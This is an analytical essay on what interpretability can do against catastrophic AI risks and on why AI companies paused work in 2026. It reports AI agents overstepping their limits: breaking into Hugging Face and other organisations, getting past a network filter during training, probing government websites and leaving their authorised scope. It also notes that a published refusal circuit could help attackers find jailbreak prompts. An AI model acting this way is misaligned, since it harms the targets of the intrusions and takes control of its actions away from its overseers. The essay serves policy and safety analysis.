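### Which routes to catastrophe explanation could block

Explanation can help most with the risk of loss of control, because that danger lies at least partly inside the system. An accurate account of a misaligned model's goals would give its developers new information and make it harder for a company to dismiss a warning as a quirk of the test.

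In misuse, the harmful intention belongs to the user rather than the model. Amodei hopes that interpretability could show what dangerous knowledge a model has and let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. Researchers have made some progress on identifying dangerous knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes PISCES, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to find the parameters associated with a concept and then edits them. In tests, it reduced a model's accuracy on forbidden topics almost to chance while mostly preserving the model's other abilities.

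But developers may not need to explain a model to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. In one experiment, researchers removed material about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained resistant even after 10,000 steps of further training on such material. This fits Segerie's view that other methods often work. Removing the material may also protect models that anyone can download better than a filter outside the model, which a user can delete. Interpretability can also help attackers. If researchers publish a description of the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, someone with access to the model can look for prompts that don't activate it.

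Explaining AI systems can do least about the gradual erosion of institutions, because the harm comes from many decisions that may each be sensible on their own. Segerie points out that nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though people understand exactly how they work. Similarly, even if people understood every model perfectly, governments would still have to decide how much of their work to hand over to AI, and companies could still replace workers faster than societies can adapt.

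Better explanations might even make society depend on AI sooner. Amodei notes that banks can't use opaque models in some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, because the law requires an explanation, and that opacity keeps AI out of other high-stakes uses too. He presents this as a drawback, and for a bank it is, but these barriers also slow the transfer of decisions from people to machines. If interpretability removes them, that transfer could speed up even if every decision is properly explained.

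### What made companies stop in 2026

Even a true warning about loss of control reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Companies stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, so we can examine why they did.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, eight days before the outside investigators published their account of the agents' motives. OpenAI already had its own access to the agents' reasoning, but the break-in was enough to show that something had gone badly wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed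 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Press reports tie the pause to its agents' behavior but differ on which incident prompted it. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent had got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

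The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The company shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the most encouraging of these cases because OpenAI acted on a warning before releasing the model to the public.

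In all of these cases, the known trigger was behaviour. No company is known to have paused because of what it found inside a model. Companies might still act on such a finding, since interpretability has not yet produced public evidence of a hidden goal as alarming as a real break-in. But the cases suggest that internal evidence would be less likely to persuade them. A break-in has victims who can complain, and engineers can reproduce a failed test. Experts have to interpret a feature labelled "deception", and they may disagree. One researcher who agreed with Nanda's criticism of interpretability doubted that such evidence would convince other people that a model was deceptive.

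Commitments made in advance could lower that bar, but Anthropic has weakened its own. In 2025, Amodei expected scans to become a key part of how the company tested and released its most capable models under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy would therefore not require the company to stop if a scan found a serious problem when it lacked such a lead.

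The reasoning behind such a change is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model carries a chance $d$ of catastrophe, and that if one company holds back, a rival will release an equally dangerous model with probability $q$. By holding back, the company reduces the risk by

$$d\,(1 - q).$$

If $d$ is 2% and $q$ is 90%, a company that holds back reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points and may lose its business. If the same evidence also persuades rivals and $q$ falls to 30%, holding back reduces the risk by 1.4 percentage points. An explanation that convinces only the company that found it is therefore worth much less than one that competitors and governments can check.

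This argument supports sharing evidence more than it supports giving up on pauses. A company that waits for a lead before it acts also gives its rivals a reason to carry on. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. To persuade rivals too, the evaluators would have to be free to share their findings with them.
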